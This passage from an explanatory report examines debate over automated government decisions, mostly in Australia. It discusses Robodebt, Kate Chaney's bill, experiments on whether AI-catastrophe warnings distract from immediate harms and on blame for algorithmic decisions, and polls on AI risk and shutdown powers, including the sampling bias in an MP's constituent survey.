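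Australians also had reason to distrust official assurances about automation, because a senior official had misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt. In *Robodebt encore?*, Weisenberger (2026) compared the bill directly with Robodebt and attacked senators for staying away from the vote. She counted 28 senators in favour, 12 against and 36 who did not vote. Australian parties routinely agree to match absences, so that count does not show how many senators were avoiding the issue. Her claim that the bill removed the right of appeal goes beyond what its text establishes. The bill became law on 20 August.

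Eighteen days later, Kate Chaney MP introduced her bill on automated decisions. She said governments "shouldn't wait for public complaints before checking a computer's homework", and warned that the government's late fix for the aged-care algorithm would not prevent the same problem in the NDIS.

### Do warnings distract people or change their minds?

These statements are well known partly because someone prominent made them or attacked them. Nobody has counted the warnings that drew no reply, so these few famous cases cannot show how often experts object or whether warnings usually lead to laws. They also cannot show what ordinary people thought.

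A common objection to talk of AI catastrophe is that it draws attention away from harms such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried them much more.

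This is good evidence that frightening headlines do not displace readers' other worries. It does not show whether ministers who spend their time on catastrophe neglect benefit systems, because parliaments have limited time for debate, while survey participants can report being worried about both.

Politicians can also change opinions by taking a side. Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, told some Americans that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. But in an experiment with 4,531 participants and 24 policy issues, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found that arguments remained about as persuasive when people learned that their own party's leader disagreed. Neither study was designed to test warnings about AI, but together they suggest that Trump's remark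 could make some of his supporters less keen on regulation while leaving them open to arguments for it.

### Do people blame officials less when an algorithm was involved?

How officials' statements are received may depend on whether a person still made the decision. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy asked representative samples of Americans about judges who received advice from an algorithm. Judges did not escape blame by following the algorithm or attract more by departing from it. Blame also did not differ significantly between judges advised by an algorithm and those advised by other sources. Officials may therefore be unable to avoid blame by relying on decision support.

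*Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) reports eight studies of hiring in which people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, and were less likely to hold the company responsible. They reacted this way mostly because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced.

The judges in the first set of experiments still decided each case, but in the hiring studies the algorithm discriminated. Automated government decisions are more like those in the hiring studies, so officials might escape some public blame by removing the caseworker. This is only an inference, since people may expect more of a government than of an employer. Robodebt's victims still blamed the government even though a computer had calculated their debts.

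### What do the polls show?

Few polls ask specifically about automated government decisions, and people who fear AI in general may not object to a program that calculates a pension. The Straits Times reported that an August 2026 survey by JWS Research found that 44 percent of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17 percent saw it as an opportunity and 28 percent were conflicted. JWS did the survey before Albanese revealed the Medicare breach, so his warning cannot explain the result.

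In *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018), a representative Pew Research Center survey of 4,594 American adults, 56 percent considered it unacceptable to use automated risk scores in parole decisions, while 42 percent considered it acceptable. The survey is old, and parole involves a prisoner's freedom, so the figures may not apply to a disputed childcare subsidy.

In Britain the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), and 88 percent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. This is strong support for a shutdown power, which legislators have mostly left out of their bills. Some people might have answered differently if the question had mentioned that a shutdown could leave a backlog of unpaid claims.

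Chaney's survey in her Perth electorate of Curtin asked directly about government decisions. She reports that more than 80 percent of respondents were uncomfortable with automated decisions about them and nearly 80 percent wanted mandatory rules. More than 760 constituents took part in the consultation, but their answers do not represent Curtin or Australia as a whole. She has not described any random sampling, and people who answer an MP's survey on this subject are likely to care about it already.

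A larger sample would not correct the bias that arises when some people are more likely to respond than others. Suppose half of an electorate is uncomfortable with automated decisions, but uncomfortable people are four times as likely to respond to a survey. Then 400 uncomfortable people respond for every 100 comfortable ones, and the survey shows 80 percent discomfort at any sample size.
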